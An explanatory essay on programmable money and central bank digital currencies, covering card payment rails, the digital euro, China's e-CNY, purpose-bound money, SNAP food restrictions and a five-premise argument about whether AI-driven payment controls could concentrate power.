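# Programmable money, AI monitoring and the concentration of power

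## Payment systems, programmable money and the argument about power

Programmable money is digital money with restrictions on its use that the holder did not choose and cannot remove. In *The digital euro*, the Banco de España (Spain's central bank) gives the example of a restaurant card that works only in restaurants and certain food shops. A programmable payment runs automatically under conditions that the payer chose, or that payer and payee agreed on. The European Central Bank (ECB) gives the example of a monthly rent transfer, as reported in Finadium's *ECB's Panetta on digital euro's intermediaries and "programmable payments"*. The landlord can spend that money on anything.

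Critics of digital currency argue that whoever sets the restrictions on how it can be spent could use them to control people. They argue that if AI also monitored payment records and selected whom to restrict, a small group could coerce a whole population, with different restrictions for each person, such as blocking one person's train tickets and another's political donations. The plausibility of this argument depends a good deal on how payments work now.

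### One card payment

When a shopper pays $40 for groceries with a credit card, the shop's terminal reads the card number, whose first digits identify the bank that issued the card. A processor, a firm that handles the shop's card traffic, sends a request to the shop's bank (the acquiring bank), which passes it over a network such as Visa or Mastercard to the shopper's bank (the issuing bank). The issuing bank approves or declines the payment, and its answer goes back to the till. The money moves from the issuing bank to the acquiring bank only later, after the banks have sorted out the details. The Congressional Research Service's *Credit Card Swipe Fees and Routing Restrictions* (2024) describes this arrangement and a shorter one, used by American Express and Discover, in which the network acts as both banks, so a single company can see the whole payment and refuse it.

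A payment rail is the set of institutions, software and rules that move money from payer to payee. Each bank on the rail keeps a ledger, a record of who holds how much, and a payment changes those ledgers. When someone pays by debit card, their bank checks that the account holds enough money before it authorises the payment, as the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *How do card payments work?* explains.

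The issuing bank can stop a single purchase before the shopper leaves the shop. Banks can also refuse to serve a merchant, which doesn't require programmable money. Stout (2025), in *Turning Credit Cards into Comprehensive Financial Surveillance*, argues that American regulators in the 2010s pressured banks into dropping lawful gun and ammunition dealers.

For most consumer purchases in the United States, the bank's record holds only the total, the date, the card details and a merchant category code, a four-digit number for the type of business. Jenner & Block's *Big Businesses Caught in the Crosshairs* points out that the code shows where someone used the card but not what they bought. A bank could refuse every payment to liquor shops, but if a customer spent $40 at a grocer, it could not tell from this record whether the groceries included a bottle of wine.

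Some systems keep more detailed records that show the sales tax separately or list each item, but banks regularly collect such data only for business cards. Stout fears that this will change. A 2024 Illinois law bars banks from charging certain card fees on taxes and tips, which would require the industry to report those amounts separately, and Stout expects item lists to follow. The law does not require item lists, and Stout was writing to oppose fee laws of this kind. Still, how specific a rule can be does depend on what data reach the party that enforces it.

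### Kinds of money

All money, except precious-metal coins and the like, is a debt owed by its issuer. A bank deposit is a commercial bank's debt to its customer, and cash is a debt of the central bank. Unlike a deposit, a banknote changes hands without a ledger entry or a third party's permission. *Legitimacy, privacy, integrity, choice* (Carstens, 2023) notes that cash makes up only a small share of the money the public uses and that deposits make up most of it.

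A central bank digital currency (CBDC) is digital money that a central bank issues. A wholesale CBDC is open only to financial institutions, which would use it to settle with one another. A retail CBDC is open to the public, and this is the kind that worries critics. In a one-tier system the central bank deals with the public directly, while in a two-tier system banks and other firms look after the customers. Tang and Si (2025), in *Central Bank Digital Currencies*, compared 26 systems and found that two-tier systems were more common. A single institution may still keep the ledger in a two-tier system. Tang and Si list the excessive power of that institution, over which outsiders have limited oversight, among the drawbacks of a ledger kept this way.

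The planned digital euro shows how banks and central banks might divide the work. According to the ECB's *FAQs on the digital euro*, banks and other payment firms would open the accounts and know their customers' names. The Eurosystem, meaning the ECB and the euro area's national central banks, would process every online payment on a central platform without being able to identify the people involved. For offline payments, made by tapping two devices together, only the payer and payee would know the details. The ECB hopes to be ready to start issuing the currency in 2029 if the necessary law passes by the end of 2026. Euronews' *Lagarde's early exit will not delay the digital euro, ECB says* (2026) reported that legislators were still negotiating the law on 11 November.

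Private companies also issue digital money in the form of stablecoins, which are tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar. Whether a stablecoin keeps that value depends on how well the company manages its reserves. Some issuers retain considerable control over tokens that other people hold. *Classifying Tokenised Money* (2025) gives the dollar stablecoin USDC as an example of a token whose issuer can freeze, blacklist or seize holdings. A freeze blocks all spending from an account, wallet or token. It is less selective than expiry dates, spending limits and approved uses, which the same classification lists separately, with China's digital yuan as the example.

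### "Absolute control"

The most quoted sentence in this debate comes from Agustín Carstens, who in 2020 was general manager of the Bank for International Settlements, a bank that serves central banks. On 19 October that year, he told an online panel of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that with a central bank digital currency (CBDC), "the central bank will have absolute control on the rules and regulations" that determine its use, and "we will have the technology to enforce that". Both quotations are in the summary accompanying the IMF's *Cross-Border Payments* (2020), and the IMF has kept the recording online.

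Carstens made the remark during a panel on cross-border payments. He was comparing a CBDC with cash, where nobody knows who is using a given $100 bill. Ledger Insights and the Spanish-language outlet CriptoNoticias both reported his example, in which a person who wants to use another country's digital currency would need the agreement of their own central bank. CriptoNoticias also reported that he called the greater degree of control good news. In the same appearance, he urged central banks to go slowly.

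The setting limits what Carstens was recommending much more than it limits the capability he described. A system that can refuse a payment because the payer lives abroad can also refuse one for another reason, if it holds the relevant data. Three years later, in his speech on legal frameworks, Carstens said that a CBDC must preserve users' privacy, the integrity of the financial system and people's freedom to choose other money, including cash. He wanted to keep buying a bottle of water in cash without being questioned, but thought that someone buying a house in cash should have to answer questions.

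The economist Kevin Dowd quotes the 2020 remark early in *Totalitarian Money?*. His bracketed insertion has the technology enforcing "that [absolute control]", though Carstens may well have meant only the rules. Dowd's objection extends beyond control, as he argues that a CBDC offers the public nothing that existing tools could not provide better. Insured deposits are already safe, and longer operating hours at the Federal Reserve would speed up American payments. People without bank accounts often distrust banks or value their privacy, and a government currency would not address either concern. Dowd also argues that depositors might move their savings out of commercial banks, making the banking system less stable, and that a central bank has a conflict of interest if it both regulates payments and sells payment services.

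Dowd argues that officials could use a CBDC against anyone whose views they disliked, even shutting that person out of the monetary economy. He rejects such a concentration of power on principle, however well its first holders might behave. He prefers competing private money, especially stablecoins. This addresses the concern about a state monopoly better than the concern about control, because stablecoin issuers may also be able to freeze tokens. Competition helps only if someone shut out by one issuer can use another, and if the state cannot order every issuer to exclude that person.

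Civil-liberties critics worry more about the records. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, warns that a CBDC would gather payment data into one searchable hub, which a later government could use for economic coercion or political retaliation. It quotes Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, who sees the danger in the possibility of abuse and does not assume that abuse would begin immediately. This argument is harder to answer than a charge of bad intent, because current officials cannot guarantee how their successors will behave.

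In *Retail Central Bank Digital Currency*, Goodell, Al Nakib and Aste (2024) share these worries but want a CBDC that people can hold directly, as they hold cash. They object that the American, British and European proposals would put intermediaries between people and their money. An operator can lock an account balance, and successive payments from the same balance can be linked. They also object to letting one body both process payments and set the rules, since it could then change the rules without warning. Where private firms run the system and a regulator only supervises it, a new rule takes effect only after all of those firms have implemented it.

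### The central banks' reply

Central bankers answer that they do not want this power. PYMNTS's *ECB Says Yes to Programmable Payments, No to Programmable Money* reported that Fabio Panetta, then a member of the ECB's executive board, said the ECB would never limit where, when or to whom people could pay in digital euros, because "central banks issue money, not vouchers". The European Commission's draft law, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2023)369* (2023), excludes programmable money, which it defines as units with "an intrinsic logic that limits each unit's full fungibility". Fungible units are interchangeable, so a euro that could buy only food would not be fully fungible.

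A second reply is that the power to block people's money already exists. Banks can freeze deposits, and Goodell and colleagues cite the Canadian lorry drivers who lost the use of their money in early 2022. On this view, a CBDC adds little to what a government can do through commercial banks. Goodell and colleagues partly agree. They doubt that digital currency in this type of account differs much from an ordinary deposit, but they see this as a reason to design something closer to cash.

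The ECB has its own argument about power. More than 60% of euro area countries have no national card system for purchases in shops, and most European consumers depend on a few foreign companies to pay by card. Those companies can already refuse payments, and European voters do not choose who runs them. Without a public alternative, the companies would keep that power.

The weak point in the first reply is the word "never". *Digital Euro* (2026), a critical commentary on the ECB's published answers, calls the word strange for a technology that its operators can easily modify when political demands change. The commentary does not oppose programmable money as such. It says age restrictions that protect the buyer's privacy might do some good, and it favours judging each feature case by case.

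### The argument in five premises

Dowd's fear of a concentration of power needs a definition before anyone can test it. Concentration of power is a state of affairs in which a few people can impose their will on many without needing the cooperation of others who could refuse. Plenty of governments have been harsh without meeting it. A ruler who depends on thousands of bank clerks, police officers and judges has to keep most of them willing, and their reluctance is a check even where the law provides none. The argument about programmable money is that software could remove the need to ask them. Set out in full, it has five premises:

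1. Whoever controls the payment rail can enforce rules on single payments before they happen.
2. AI can choose the targets across a whole population.
3. The targets have no adequate exit, meaning no other way to earn, save and pay.
4. Only a few people are needed to run the system.
5. Technical and legal limits would not stop those who control it.

If all five premises hold, a few people could set conditions on anyone's daily life and enforce them by blocking payments. They would not need to restrict many people, since those who knew that a donation or a journey might leave them unable to buy groceries would often restrain themselves. The argument does not show that anyone would want to use this power. It also does not require a CBDC, because the same premises could hold for bank deposits or stablecoins if the companies running them were obedient enough.

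If any one premise fails, the result is less severe, though it can still be serious. A government that cannot enforce rules on individual payments can still freeze whole accounts or punish people afterwards, but these methods are crude and hard to apply to millions of people at once without damaging the economy the government depends on. If AI cannot choose targets well, officials must either pick people by hand, which takes staff, or apply rules to broad categories. A careless government might use a bad system anyway, and people wrongly flagged would suffer as much as the intended targets.

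People who have a workable exit can get around a restriction, though not equally easily, since a person living on state benefits would not have the same ways out as a person with savings abroad. If running the system takes many people who could refuse, it may still be oppressive, but power stays spread among those whose help the rulers need. If the limits hold, the dangerous capability either does not exist or goes unused for as long as courts, engineers and legislators keep it that way.

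The premises are matters of degree, and they depend on one another. A payment design that hides the payer is a technical limit, and it also deprives the AI of the records it would need. A government that withdraws cash removes an alternative and also brings more payments into the recorded system. Dowd's own evidence complicates the argument, because he stresses that hardly anyone uses the CBDCs already issued in places such as the Bahamas, Jamaica and Nigeria. A currency that people can ignore gives its operator very little power over them, unless the government takes away what they use instead.

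## How rules are attached to money and payments

Every electronic payment has to pass a test before the money moves, like the issuing bank's check on the $40 of groceries. The test amounts to a function:

`decision = authorise(payer, payee, amount, goods, place, time, rules)`

The function returns allow, refuse or hold. A held payment waits until missing information arrives or a person reviews it. In the simplest version, a payment must satisfy every rule, so adding a rule can block payments that used to go through but can never permit one that the existing rules block.

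Premise 1, about enforcing rules on individual payments, depends on these inputs. One of them is the rule set, so someone with permission to edit it can change what millions of people can buy without modifying the rest of the software.

### Where the function runs

The function can run in the token itself, in the central ledger, or at the customer's bank or wallet provider. George, Dryja and Narula (2023), in *A Framework for Programmability in Digital Currency*, compare these locations for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's digital currency group. They focus mostly on trust, because the location determines who can change a rule once people rely on it.

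A token can carry its rule in a smart contract, a program on a shared ledger that releases money when its conditions are met. Bitcoin has a limited form of this, in which a coin can carry a short script that every validating computer runs before accepting a payment. The script normally governs only the next payment. The network needs a more powerful language to make a restriction follow the coin from owner to owner. That language could allow "covenants", which limit the scripts a coin can carry later, or it could work like Ethereum's, whose programs can read and change a shared record of balances. George and colleagues point out that an issuer could use either kind of language to control how later holders spend its money.

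In a central ledger, the rule is part of the system's own code. George and colleagues' examples for a CBDC are money that expires and money that people can send only to approved addresses. The operator of a central ledger can change the code alone, whereas a change to Bitcoin's code takes effect only if enough of the people running the network install it. The central ledger's users also can't check what its code does. George and colleagues warn that this might give the operator "too much fine-grained control over the currency people use", and want credible outside oversight. *CBDC Governance* (2024), a Canadian working paper, raises the same problem about privacy, since later officials could override the safeguards in place at launch.

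A bank or wallet provider can run the function on its own customers' accounts, as card issuers do now. The rule then covers only that firm's customers, unless the state orders every firm to apply it. This doesn't require a programmable currency. George and colleagues note that a state could add the rule to the standard software interfaces it already makes banks offer.

For that reason they separate restrictions from programmability. Building on *What is programmable money?* (Lee, 2021), they define programmable money as money that comes with instructions for writing programs and a guarantee that those programs will run as written. On their definition, a CBDC would not count as programmable if its operator could make everyone's money expire but users could not write programs of their own, so the absence of programmability would do little to reassure people worried about control.

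People can also automate payments from their own computers, for instance with a script that logs in to the bank and sends the rent each month. Companies do this on a large scale. The Moneyness blog post *Programmable money isn't new, we've had it* (2020) gives the example of Microsoft, whose software pays tens of thousands of suppliers, employees and others without anyone signing a cheque. With programmable payments like these, the payer can switch the program off, and the program doesn't restrict anyone else's money.

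### Kinds of rule and the data they need

| Rule | What it does | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Payee list | Allows only listed payees, or blocks them | The payee's identity |
| Merchant category | Allows or blocks a type of business | The shop's category code |
| Item-level limit | Allows or blocks particular goods | The contents of the basket, from the shop's till |
| Expiry | Blocks spending after a date | The time, and which units carry the date |
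| Area limit | Blocks spending outside a place | The shop's address or the payer's location |
| Spending cap | Blocks spending above a total | A record of earlier payments |
| Freeze | Blocks all spending | The account or token to block |
| Clawback | Takes money back | The account or token, and the power to debit it without the holder's consent |

Several of these rules need very little information. A merchant category rule, for instance, can use the code that card payments already carry.

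Enforcing a spending cap requires a record of past spending. *ERC-7291* (Orchid-Dev, Liew and colleagues, 2023), a draft standard for Ethereum tokens, describes an issuer who wants people to spend no more than half of a grant in supermarkets. One program tracks each person's supermarket spending, and another checks the total before the next payment. For a person with accounts at three banks, the cap would work only if the banks shared their totals.

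Expiry creates a different problem, because the units in an ordinary account are interchangeable. If someone holds 100 expiring units and 100 ordinary ones and spends 50, the ledger needs a rule for which 50 were spent. The simplest remedy is to keep the expiring money in a separate balance.

An area limit can often be enforced using the shop's address, without tracking the payer. Some states now stop recipients of the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the food benefit once called food stamps, from buying soda or candy with it. Under the US Department of Agriculture's *Clarifications on Food Restriction Waivers and Retailer Compliance* (2025), a walk-in shop applies the rules of the state it is in. A warehouse filling an online order applies the rules of the state that issued the card, which it can tell from the card number. A recipient from Indiana, which restricts soft drinks,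 could therefore buy them with SNAP in a shop in Illinois, which has no such restriction, but could not order them from a warehouse.

### Why goods are harder than shops

Item-level rules depend on data from the shop's till, because the bank normally receives only the total. Federal law already applies such rules to SNAP by excluding alcohol, tobacco and hot food. In November 2026, USDA's *SNAP Food Restriction Waivers* listed 23 states with approval to exclude more items, although a court order still blocked the restrictions in four of them.

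Tills identify products by barcode, while most states write their rules about broad categories, as a sponsored article in Grocery Dive pointed out, so somebody has to turn "candy" into a list of barcodes. According to Food Dive, retailers drew up these lists themselves, and their trade association, FMI, asked USDA and the states to review them. The lists also need updating. FMI's *State Patchwork of SNAP Requirements Will Create Challenges for Food Retailers, Participants* (2025) reports more than 650,000 food and drink products on the American market, with about 20,000 new ones each year. An average grocery store stocks 32,000 items, and FMI expected its members to need monthly software updates.

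The lawyers Brown and Muradyants (2026) cite industry estimates that put the cost of implementing the restrictions at more than $1.6 billion. Retailers have an interest in stressing the cost, but the states' definitions can be checked, and they conflict. Brown and Muradyants describe a chocolate-covered granola bar that recipients can buy with SNAP in Idaho and Louisiana but not in Oklahoma. The state requests described in *Aragon v. Rollins* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026) differ just as much. Colorado wanted to exclude soft drinks with natural or artificial sweeteners, whereas Tennessee wanted to keep drinks sweetened with aspartame, so recipients could buy a diet cola in Tennessee but not in Colorado. Iowa used its tax department's list of taxable foods.

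The restrictions still changed what people bought. CBS News' *SNAP restrictions cut soda purchases but raise stigma concerns, study finds* (2026) reported that recipients' purchases of sugary drinks fell by more than 12% between January and June 2026. The figure comes from Allcott, Finkelstein and colleagues (2026), who also found that where a state excluded only some sugary drinks, households partly switched to the others. The restrictions had this modest effect even though recipients could easily get around them by buying soda with their own money.

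### A food grant in code

Suppose a city gives a resident 100 units to spend only on food, in one district, within 30 days. If the tills send item lists, the rule could look like this:

```
rules = {food: FOOD_BARCODES, area: "North District", last_day: 30}

authorise(payer, payee, amount, goods, place, time, rules):
    if amount > grant_left(payer):            return refuse
    if goods is missing:                      return hold
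    if any item in goods not in rules.food:   return refuse
    if place is not rules.area:               return refuse
    if time > rules.last_day:                 return refuse
    return allow
```

On day 12, the resident buys bread and rice for 18 units at a shop in the district. The payment passes all five tests, and 82 units remain. If the basket also contained soap, the function would reject the whole payment unless the till could split the bill. From day 31, the resident can no longer use any remaining units.

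The city then changes the first test:

```
    if amount > grant_left(payer) or payer in BLOCKED:   return refuse
```

If the resident is on the `BLOCKED` list, they can no longer buy bread on day 12 or any other day. The code is the same whether the list contains people who obtained the grant by fraud or people who went to a demonstration. It needs no extra data from the shop, and the city can add or remove names between purchases.

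In the published designs, the operator could change who can be paid without changing any code. Orchid-Dev and colleagues require every payee to be on an approved list and absent from a banned list, so the owner of the token program only has to edit a list. Their standard provides for a public notice of each edit, which would let outsiders see that an address had been banned, but not necessarily whose it was or why.

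*ERC-7994* (Yadav, Kothawade and Singh, 2025) extends the standard to several conditions at once, such as a date, a proof of identity and an approved list. A separate program checks each condition, and an administrator can replace that program to change what counts as "eligible" without changing the token. Examples include aid that people can spend only on food and medicine, and wages that unlock monthly and only for approved vendors.

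### Purpose bound money

The idea behind both standards comes from Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore. Its *Purpose Bound Money (PBM) Technical Whitepaper*, first published in June 2023, describes a restriction that is held in a wrapper around ordinary digital money and lifted after use.

To make a $10 bookshop voucher, for example, the creator locks ten ordinary digital dollars in a program, which issues a wrapped token to the holder. When the holder pays an approved bookshop, the program releases the ten ordinary dollars to the shop, which can spend them on anything. If the terms let the holder give the voucher to a friend, the friend receives it still under the same restrictions. A transfer to someone on the banned list fails. After the expiry date, the holder can't use the voucher, and the creator can take the money back.

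The Monetary Authority of Singapore prefers this wrapper to writing rules into the currency itself. People might be less willing to accept money with conditions built in, and each new condition would mean reprogramming all the money in circulation. Issuing several versions of the currency would leave units that were not interchangeable. The wrapper also allows one body to issue the money and another to set the conditions, so that neither sees everything, although a single body can take both roles.

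The wrapper benefits the shop and the currency more than the holder, whose money stays restricted until they spend it. This hardly matters for a book voucher. But a worker paid in wrapped money, as in the wage example from Yadav and colleagues, would face the same restrictions every payday, even though they disappear each time the worker pays a shop.

### Hard cases

One definition of programmable money is money with restrictions that the holder did not choose and cannot remove. This definition needs testing on less obvious examples. In *Programming Money Without Programmable Money*, Lee and Martin (2026) call the usual distinction from programmable payments "blurry at best". They instead ask whether people can pass the restricted claim on to someone else, and whether spending it as intended gives the payee ordinary money. Pure programmable money can be passed on but never becomes ordinary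 money, while the claim in a pure programmable payment cannot be passed on but gives the payee ordinary money when spent as intended.

A direct debit to an electricity company is a programmable payment under either approach. The customer agreed to it and can cancel it, and the company receives ordinary money.

Lee and Martin classify a gift card as a hybrid because the recipient can give it away and the shop ends up with ordinary money. Under the definition based on choice, the card's classification depends on whether its holder chose the restriction. Someone who buys a coffee card for personal use did, while someone who gets one as a birthday present did not. The present still does no harm, because it adds to the money the person already has.

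A child's bank card also meets the definition if a parent has blocked it from being used on gambling sites, because the child did not choose the block and cannot lift it. Most people would approve of this block, but the definition describes only a mechanism and leaves open whether anyone should use it. An adult whose benefits office held the same controls would be in the same technical position.

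If an account is frozen, the function returns "refuse" whatever the other inputs are. A freeze therefore fits the wording of the definition, but banks can freeze ordinary deposits, so counting freezes would make all bank money programmable. The term is more useful if it covers only restrictions that allow some payments and block others, with freezes treated separately.

A tax refund that people must spend by June is programmable money even if it can buy anything, because the taxpayer didn't choose the deadline. How much the deadline restricts the taxpayer depends on whether it stays attached to the money after the first payment. If it disappears, the taxpayer can send the refund to a sister in May and ask her to send back ordinary money, unless the rules also limit who can receive the refund. If it stays, the sister has only weeks to spend the money, and by the end of May shops would probably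 accept it only at a discount.

Lee and Martin expect people to be wary of money they have to investigate before accepting, so they conclude that programmable money is unlikely to circulate widely and may not be a serious concern. That is reasonable where people can refuse the money, as a shopkeeper can, but it is much less reassuring for a pensioner whose pension is paid only in that form.

### Refusal before the act and punishment after it

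Most laws leave people physically able to break them. The state then has to notice the violation, bring a case and prove it, and the accused can argue that the rule is unlawful or that an exception should apply. When the authorisation function refuses a payment, there is no arrest or trial, and the payer cannot break the rule and contest it later.

SNAP rules are enforced both by penalising misuse afterwards and by blocking purchases at the till. Under the ordinary federal rules, a recipient loses the benefit after a court or agency finds that they misused it, and knowing misuse can bring criminal penalties. Nobody has to make such a finding when the till won't accept SNAP for a can of soda. After a 90-day grace period, USDA investigators check whether shops are complying by trying to buy restricted items. A shop that sells them first gets a warning letter and loses its authorisation only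 after a second offence. It can ask for a review before the loss takes effect, while a shopper whose purchase is refused has no comparable procedure.

People can still challenge the rule itself. Recipients in five states sued in March 2026, and on 22 June the court threw out USDA's approval of all five states' restrictions. USDA had relied on a part of the law for making the programme more efficient, but projects to improve health fall under a different part with stricter requirements. It had also failed to give the public 30 days' notice. The court took no position on whether the restrictions were a good idea.

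By then four of the five states had already started, and their restrictions stayed in force while the case went on. The ruling did not end them at once. Nebraska DHHS's *SNAP Food Waiver Update* (2026), issued by the state's health department on 2 July, said that many retailers would need time to update their systems before the restrictions were lifted. In November, USDA was listing Nebraska again, with a new start date of 1 December. The operator of a central ledger could have removed and restored the rule much faster.

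Blocking a forbidden payment has some advantages over punishing it afterwards. Declining a poor person's payment for a can of soda is kinder than prosecuting them for buying it, and a till applies the rule to everyone, whereas police and prosecutors may single out people they dislike. This is a good argument for blocking payments when the restriction is trivial, but it gets weaker as more depends on the payment. Someone who thinks a ban on donating to a party is unjust can ordinarily donate anyway and make the state defend the ban in court. If the payment is blocked, they can still sue, but the party goes without the money in the meantime.

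### Misfires

Another objection is that crude rules wrongly block some ordinary purchases. The SNAP recipients who sued said they needed some of the restricted drinks because of type 1 diabetes or kidney problems, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. Diabetics commonly treat low blood sugar with a sugary drink. The restrictions covered every recipient in each state, and no one could opt out for any reason. Checking barcodes against a list also can't take a customer's illness into account, as a cashier might.

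Misfires are a reason not to use such rules, and they also count against premise 1. Rules that repeatedly block harmless purchases lead to complaints and lawsuits, which a government that hopes for quiet obedience would want to avoid. The government could have the function return "hold" in doubtful cases and let a person decide, but with tens of thousands of products in each shop, that would take a lot of staff.

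Rules about people and payees are much easier to apply than rules about goods, which require shops to work out what counts as candy, for example. The operator can block donations to a particular charity using the charity's account number.

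## Programmable money in use: the digital yuan, India's e-rupee and dollar stablecoins

China's digital yuan has all the parts an operator would need to stop payments to a particular charity, but its best-known critics haven't documented the authorities using it that way. India has tried limiting what people can buy with its e-rupee, on a far smaller scale. The companies that issue dollar stablecoins routinely freeze tokens, though their contracts can't distinguish between purchases.

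### How the digital yuan works

China's central bank, the People's Bank of China (PBOC), began studying a digital currency in 2014 and started pilots in late 2019. The design combines accounts, "coin strings" and smart contracts, according to an article by PBOC deputy governor Lu Lei, translated as *Deputy Governor of the PBC Explains in Detail How Digital RMB and Blockchain Integrate* (2025). Users hold the currency, officially the e-CNY, in a wallet, which is an account with a bank or payment company. A coin string is a piece of encrypted data that serves as a banknote. Each one has its own identity, so the system can trace it, according to Caixin's *Digital Yuan Overhaul Targets Mass Adoption, Cross-Border Use* (2026). In principle, coin strings in one wallet could therefore expire on different dates, and expiring money would not need a separate balance.

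Ten institutions run the wallets and connect customers to the system. Eight are large banks, and the other two are WeBank and MYbank, the online banks of Tencent and Ant, which also own China's dominant payment apps, WeChat Pay and Alipay. All ten use a single ledger and encrypted machines that the central bank's digital currency institute built. Because the system has two tiers, a rule could run at one bank or, through the shared ledger, across the whole country.

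The central bank promises "controllable anonymity", meaning that small payments stay anonymous while large ones are traceable. *Evaluating the Wallet-Based DCEP* (2025), a legal study from Shanghai, describes how this worked before a reform in 2026. A phone number was enough to get a wallet that could hold 10,000 yuan (about $1,500) and pay out 2,000 at a time, while people who proved their identity at a bank counter got a wallet with almost no limits. Banks also sold prepaid cards that held up to 5,000 yuan, and buyers who loaded less than 1,000 didn't even have to give a phone number.

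A phone number gives less protection than it seems to, because Chinese law requires people to register SIM cards under their real names. According to the study, though, a bank can't get the name from the phone company without the owner's consent. That requirement would be more effective against a curious bank employee than against the police.

The central bank also splits the records between two centres, one holding the payments and the other holding users' identities and encrypted keys. Staff at the first can see that a wallet paid a bookshop but not whose wallet it is, and neither centre can open the other's database without permission. Enforcement bodies can combine the two sets of records if the central bank's rules allow it. The arrangement therefore hides purchases well from shops and advertisers but rather poorly from the state, because the central bank both separates the records and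 sets the rules for combining them.

### From digital cash to deposit money

Until the end of 2025, the e-CNY was a debt of the central bank, like a banknote, and paid no interest. Since 1 January 2026, a balance in a bank's wallet has been a debt of that bank. Deposit insurance covers it up to 500,000 yuan, and the bank must pay interest if the customer has registered under a real name, according to Conventus Law's *China Unveils New Framework For Digital Yuan (e-CNY) Operations And Ecosystem*. Lu told a conference in October 2026 that the change addressed banks' worry that digital cash would draw deposits away from them.

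Strictly speaking, the e-CNY that households hold is therefore no longer a CBDC. The Human Rights Foundation, a New York group that campaigns against authoritarian governments, asks in its *China CBDC Tracker* why anyone needs a central bank currency that amounts to "bank money with extra steps". It suspects that the central bank wants to put the whole banking system on one ledger. Control depends much more on who runs the ledger than on who owes the money, and the central bank still runs the ledger.

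The change did alter the user's position in one respect. The Shanghai study had compared the old wallet to a safe deposit box, because a bank could neither lend out the contents nor take them to settle a customer's debts. That comparison hardly fits the new balance, which the bank owes to the customer and can manage as its own funding. In exchange, customers got interest and insurance. The interest rule also gives people a reason to identify themselves, though a weak one, because Chinese banks pay very little on current accounts.

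On 21 October 2026 the central bank's operating centre announced an upgrade that combines issuance, retail and wholesale payments, blockchain services and smart contracts in one system, so a bank can use them all through a single connection. A separate framework sets common standards for smart contracts. Xinhua's *China upgrades digital yuan system to expand payment, smart contract services* (2026) reported that institutions would be able to share and reuse these services. Reuse makes new restrictions easier to introduce. A bank that has written a rule for one city's heating subsidy could adapt it for another's, and it could adapt a rule with a worse purpose in the same way.

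### What 31 trillion yuan does not show

China Daily's *China upgrades e-CNY infrastructure for digital deposit era* (2026) reports that by the end of September 2026, people, companies and public bodies had made 4.3 billion e-CNY transactions worth about 31 trillion yuan ($4.65 trillion). In September alone, there were 99.67 million transactions worth 1.87 trillion yuan. They averaged about 18,800 yuan ($2,800) each, far more than a household spends on a trip to buy groceries, which suggests that the large totals don't reflect everyday spending. The number of transactions had risen 12% in a year and their value 123%, so the average size had roughly doubled.

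Most of the money must therefore be moving in large payments, presumably between companies, banks and public bodies. The totals don't separate these from purchases in shops, so we can't tell from them how many households use the currency or how often. Even if every transaction in September had been a household purchase, there would have been only one for every fourteen people in China.

Wallet counts are no better as a measure of use. Lu reported 230 million personal wallets opened through the official app by November 2025, but reports from the end of 2021 had already put the number of users at 261 million. The two figures may measure different things, and neither shows how many people still pay with their wallets.

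Communications of the ACM's *Fintech Innovation in China* called e-CNY usage "minuscule". It put the combined volume of Alipay and WeChat Pay at about $70 trillion in 2023, against about $1 trillion for the e-CNY over its first four years. Most people who opened a wallet seem to have done so for free coupons or because somebody required it. Some cities paid their employees in e-CNY, and employees moved the money to ordinary bank accounts, where it earned interest and they could spend it in more places. The e-CNY began paying interest in January 2026, which removed one reason to move the money. A 12% rise in transactions is a small response, although transactions might have grown more slowly without the interest.

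This bears on premise 3, that the targets have no adequate exit. Today, a Chinese shopper whose e-CNY wallet stopped working would open another payment app and probably lose very little. But the government can put pressure on those apps too, so a shopper who leaves the e-CNY is still within the state's reach.

### Coupons, prepayments and loans

Most smart contracts in use govern money with an obvious purpose. One common use protects customers who pay in advance, for example for a course of lessons. The customer moves the fee into a sub-wallet, and the contract releases it to the school as the school delivers the lessons. If the school closes halfway through, the unspent part should go back to the customer. The Shanghai study notes that this protection can still fail, because a bankruptcy court may treat money that has reached the school's own wallet as the school's property. The arrangement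 is a programmable payment because both sides agreed to the condition.

Wage contracts work in a similar way. In Xiong'an, a new city south of Beijing, China Construction Bank used them to pay migrant building workers. The contracts benefited the workers by preventing their employers, the contractors, from spending the wage money on something else.

Consumption coupons are programmable money in the full sense. In an early lottery in Shenzhen, 50,000 winners shared about $1.5 million, which they could spend at any of 3,389 places before it expired. About 1.9 million people had applied, which suggests that people don't much mind restrictions on money they get for nothing. Local governments later gave out 340 million yuan in coupons that people couldn't exchange for cash.

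Loans are a harder case. In October 2023 the Agricultural Bank of China and the liquor maker Luzhou Laojiao arranged e-CNY loans for the company's distributors. The contract released the money only for approved payments, and the bank tracked it throughout. Distributors chose to borrow, though they may have had few other lenders, and they could not remove the condition afterwards. Ordinary business loans also restrict how the money is used, but a borrower can breach those restrictions, which this contract would not allow.

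In the Shanghai study's subsidy example, a ministry grants a sick man 10,000 yuan for medicine through a charity. The money is held in the charity's wallet, but only the hospital can release it. This restricts the officials and charity workers who handle the money along the way, where much of the theft from aid programmes happens. It also prevents the patient from spending the money on a wheelchair if he decides he needs one more.

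In nearly all of these cases, the restricted money adds to what the person already had, or the restriction protects the person from somebody else. None of them puts a new condition on savings or on wages already paid. Extending the restrictions to that money would be a small technical step, since the same contract could hold any balance, but it would be a large political step and clearly different from a coupon scheme.

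### The case that the digital yuan is a tool of surveillance

*The Programmable State* (Fanusie and Jin, 2025) makes the fullest argument against the e-CNY. Yaya Fanusie is a former CIA analyst who now works for a cryptocurrency trade group, and Emily Jin studies China's economy. They argue that the currency's two-tier design and smart contracts let the Chinese government track payments more closely and make the economy more "intelligible" to planners. They warn of lost privacy and of retaliation against foreign firms, and want the US government to ban Americans from using the currency.

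Fanusie explained the reasoning on the podcast Secrets and Spies. Banks everywhere monitor their customers and report suspicious payments, and officials can then ask for more information. Even in China, where a bank won't refuse, officials still have to ask. With the e-CNY, payment data pass through infrastructure that the state runs. The central bank can study the data in bulk without names and identify the people involved when it wants to. Fanusie and Jin also found in local press reports on the pilots that the currency was linked to pensions, social security and identity cards, which brings a person's payments and entitlements together.

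They then turn from surveillance to blocking payments. In Fanusie's example, an American basketball official praises the Hong Kong protests, and Chinese fans can't use their wallets to buy game tickets until the league apologises. He compares this with what happened to the clothing chain H&M after it expressed concern about forced labour by Uyghurs, a Muslim minority. Its products vanished from Chinese shopping sites and its shops from ride-hailing apps. Of payment blocks that target foreigners or ethnic groups, Fanusie said, "I'm not saying that they've done this, but this is possible."

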